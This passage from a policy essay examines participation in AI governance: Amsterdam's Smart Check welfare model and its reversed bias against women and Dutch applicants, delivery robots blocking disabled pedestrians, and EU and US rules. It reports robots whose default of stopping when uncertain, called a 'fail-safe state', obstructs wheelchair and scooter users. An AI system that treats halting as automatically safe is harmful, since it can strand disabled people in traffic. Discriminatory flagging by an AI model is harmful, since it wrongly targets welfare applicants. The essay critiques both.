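In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check to test whether it was unbiased and whether it found problem applications better than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly rose, while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city could have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold for flagging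 applications, but there was no similarly obvious way to fix the new bias.

The city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' version is more persuasive because it breaks the results down by group, but it relies on totals the city calculated for them. The city could not compare the model with the caseworkers' check over the same period because the model had replaced that check during the pilot.

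Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped Smart Check in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the system did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city estimated that it had spent around €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Smart Check was stopped 20 months after the Participation Council asked for this. In its overview, the city credits citizen participation with a crucial role in the development phase, and the Council did change the model, but it could only advise. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check after a poor pilot, and the project manager had earlier taken equal error rates in a test as permission to continue. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept the system, even though equal error rates would not have answered the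 Council's objection that screening everyone was disproportionate. The city discontinued the Council in 2024.

The decision also left an existing bias in place, because Amsterdam returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that stopping was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, replied that the Council had always called the existing system discriminatory. Opposing the model did not commit her to defending the caseworkers. Still, the city had promised a report on their biases and had postponed it several times by 2025.

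Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also recommended stopping. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Benefit recipients might well have welcomed such an algorithm, but nobody had invited them to choose its purpose.

### Robots on the pavement

Private companies own most delivery robots, but cities have some power over them because they run on public pavements. Disabled pedestrians have complained about the robots for years. Girma (2020), who is deafblind, describes in *The robots occupying our sidewalks* how she and her guide dog stopped in front of one in California. The robot halted about a foot from the dog's nose and stayed there until she walked around it.

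Girma recounts the experience of Emily Ackerman, who uses a power wheelchair. Ackerman was crossing a busy four-lane road when she found a robot blocking the dropped kerb she needed. To get out of the traffic, she had to force her chair up the kerb beside the robot. Doing so jolted her painfully and could have left her stuck.

In September 2025 Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, filmed a delivery robot repeatedly moving into the path of his mobility scooter in West Hollywood. The robot then stopped suddenly and he ran into it. Its owner, Serve Robotics, told reporters that software meant to predict pedestrians' movements and give way had obstructed him, according to Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025). The company described the full stop as the robot's "fail-safe state".

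All three people had trouble with a robot that was standing still or had just stopped. A stationary robot on the only ramp endangers a wheelchair user in the road, although engineers reasonably treat stopping as the safe response to uncertainty, and it usually is for someone who can step aside. A designer could learn about this danger from one conversation with Ackerman, so these cases support involving disabled people early, even if they have no veto.

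Chaney asked for involvement rather than a ban. He wanted Serve Robotics to set up an accessibility council, and Soap Central reported that the company said it was "fast-tracking" one. On its website, under the heading "community co-design", Serve says it already works with older people and disability advocates, but it describes this work as seeking their feedback.

The British walking charity Living Streets wants a ban on delivery robots. In October 2026 it cited a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said the robots should not be on pavements, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The charity gave no sample size or dates for the poll. If the poll is sound, one cannot object that a ban would let a small minority block something popular.

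The companies' main reply is that robots replace cars. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026) reports that a Coco Robotics representative told councillors it made no sense to send a two-ton car to deliver a one-pound burrito. Robots might also benefit pedestrians. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that cities are exploring whether the robots' data and revenue could help improve pavements. Girma had hoped that contactless delivery would help blind people during the pandemic, but the ordering app did not work with her phone's screen reader.

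Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, says that people can easily list fears in theory, but on real streets the robots "blend in". This may be true for most pedestrians. Suppose 100 robots each make ten trips a day, and one trip in 1,000 blocks somebody who cannot get past. Somebody would be blocked about once a day, but an observer would see almost nothing go wrong. A trial meant to inform a decision about disabled people has to record these encounters separately.

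### What cities had decided by late 2026

Chicago's council approved a pilot in 2022 to test whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users" (City of Chicago, 2022). About 100 robots were running in the city by early 2026. After an online meeting and a survey of residents, the alderman for the 1st Ward refused to let the companies expand in the ward, but the existing service stayed, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reported that several Coco robots set off at once at the end of August and crowded a sidewalk, and that the company blamed a "deployment error" and apologised.

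In California, Glendale's councillors worried about crowded pavements and delivery workers' jobs, and drafted a moratorium. They then decided to develop a citywide pilot instead of imposing the moratorium immediately, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. Culver City approved a one-year pilot in August 2026. The British government plans new trials under a bill before Parliament. Local leaders would decide whether to hold them, and the government has promised a public consultation before any permanent rules.

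These governments have mostly limited the robots or studied them, but a government can also refuse them. In December 2021 Toronto's council barred delivery robots from the city's pavements after its accessibility advisory committee raised concerns.

Whether a system stops or continues when nobody acts may matter as much as who can object to it. CBS News reports that Chicago's pilot will end in May 2027 unless the City Council votes to continue it. An end date like this gives people with little influence an advantage that a workshop cannot, because the companies have to win the vote. In Britain, by Living Streets' count, robots were already running in seven towns and cities before the national rules existed, so campaigners there have to persuade somebody to remove them.

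### What EU law requires

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and revised it in 2026, after the European Commission proposed postponing most of the duties for high-risk systems. Anyone relying on the 2024 articles should check their current wording and start dates.

The 2024 Act bans some systems, including certain forms of social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Legislators chose these bans, and the people affected cannot add to them. Most of the Act's remaining duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for welfare. Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk, but pavement delivery is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

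Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, override its output and interrupt it. The organisation using the system appoints the overseers. In Amsterdam they would have been city staff, so an applicant could not have interrupted the system herself.

**Accessibility.** Developers must make high-risk systems meet the accessibility requirements in existing EU directives. This duty concerns the outcome and does not require participation.

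The EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most kinds of high-risk system. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people might suffer and what to do if it happens, and then notify a regulator of the results. The same rules apply to organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The Act's introductory text recommends, but does not require, involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate. The assessment does not give those groups a vote or oblige an organisation to stop if they object.

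Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This counts as "informing" on Arnstein's ladder of participation. People can complain to a regulator and, for some decisions that significantly affect them, ask for an explanation.

The law names inclusive design and stakeholder participation as possible subjects of voluntary codes of conduct. The EU and its member states are supposed to encourage such codes, but a company that ignores them breaks no law. ISO 9241-210 is also voluntary unless a contract or another law requires it.

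In a working paper, Deman (2026) concludes that the Act can help to reduce bias in algorithms but is badly suited to preventing discrimination as a legal matter. That task stays with the EU's older anti-discrimination law. Deman also finds a gap concerning "emergent bias". Such a gap would matter in a case like Smart Check, where a bias that the team thought it had removed came back in the opposite direction once the model was in use.

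### What US rules require

The main American framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that organisations collect and use feedback from people outside the team that built a system, decide whether development or deployment should go ahead at all, and have a way to switch the system off. This comes closer to addressing refusal than most guidance on participation, but it leaves the decision to the organisation. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

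Federal agencies have firmer duties. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, provide human oversight and a way to appeal, and consult end users and the public. They are supposed to stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced specifically mentioned consulting affected communities. Neither memorandum applied to a city's pavement robots or a private hospital.

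| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Oversight and accessibility for high-risk AI; a rights assessment by some organisations that use it | Federal agencies consult users and the public about high-impact AI |
| Recommendation | Involve affected groups in the rights assessment | Seek outside feedback and decide whether to proceed (NIST) |
| Encouragement | Voluntary codes on inclusive design and participation | No equivalent in these two documents |

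Disabled Americans have gained more from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which has little to do with participation in design. Girma recalls how activists used it to make cities install dropped kerbs and repair pavements. They could go to court over a missing ramp whether or not anyone had consulted them. Because the law protected an inclusive outcome, it also gave them bargaining power over the design process.

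### The proposed right to AI

Mushkani and colleagues propose a "right to AI" that would give people an enforceable role much earlier. The name comes from the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should collectively shape the place where they live. Existing rights to an explanation or an appeal let people challenge what a system has done to them. The right to AI would also give them a say in the system's objectives, its data and how much risk is acceptable.

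They offer four arguments for it: people should have a say in decisions that affect the public; systems trained on large datasets can overlook minority values; a few companies should not control how everyone else learns about the world; and because many people produce the data, they should share control over it. The last argument is the most distinctive, but it would give a say to people who contributed data, and the people a system harms may not be among them. For example, a delivery robot could hit a pedestrian who supplied none of its training images.

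Mushkani and colleagues imagine local AI councils, public audits and jointly managed data. They acknowledge that technical oversight or legal responsibility may limit participation in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. A bad system can also do the most damage in those areas, so a definition of the right would need to specify who makes the final decision in them.

Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis, develops the idea for AI that cities use in public spaces. It lists six minimum entitlements:

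- notice that a city is using AI
- participation with real power
- documents that people can understand
- a way to contest decisions and obtain a remedy
- data practices that do not exploit contributors
- representation of differing views

The thesis adds prohibitions that no consultation could override. It also proposes procurement rules that would require a city to reapprove a system after major changes and to include end dates in contracts. A city could write much of this into its contracts without waiting for a national law.

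Mushkani's experiments in Montreal show how hard it can be to determine what "the community" wants. Over two years, 30 community organisations helped create a dataset for adapting an image generator to local ideas of inclusive public space. At an evaluation workshop, residents preferred the adapted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, but had no preference in the other 1,100. The adapted model's support was therefore 70% if only the clear choices are counted, but 33% if all the judgements are. Mushkani argues that a city should record such indifference and disagreement openly instead of reducing them to a single score.

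The right to AI is still a proposal, and its effect would depend on what "power" means in practice. If people had only a right to notice and consultation, Amsterdam could still have treated its Participation Council as it did and run the pilot. The Council would have needed the power to suspend the project until elected councillors had voted on it, and a legal guarantee that the city could not abolish the Council.
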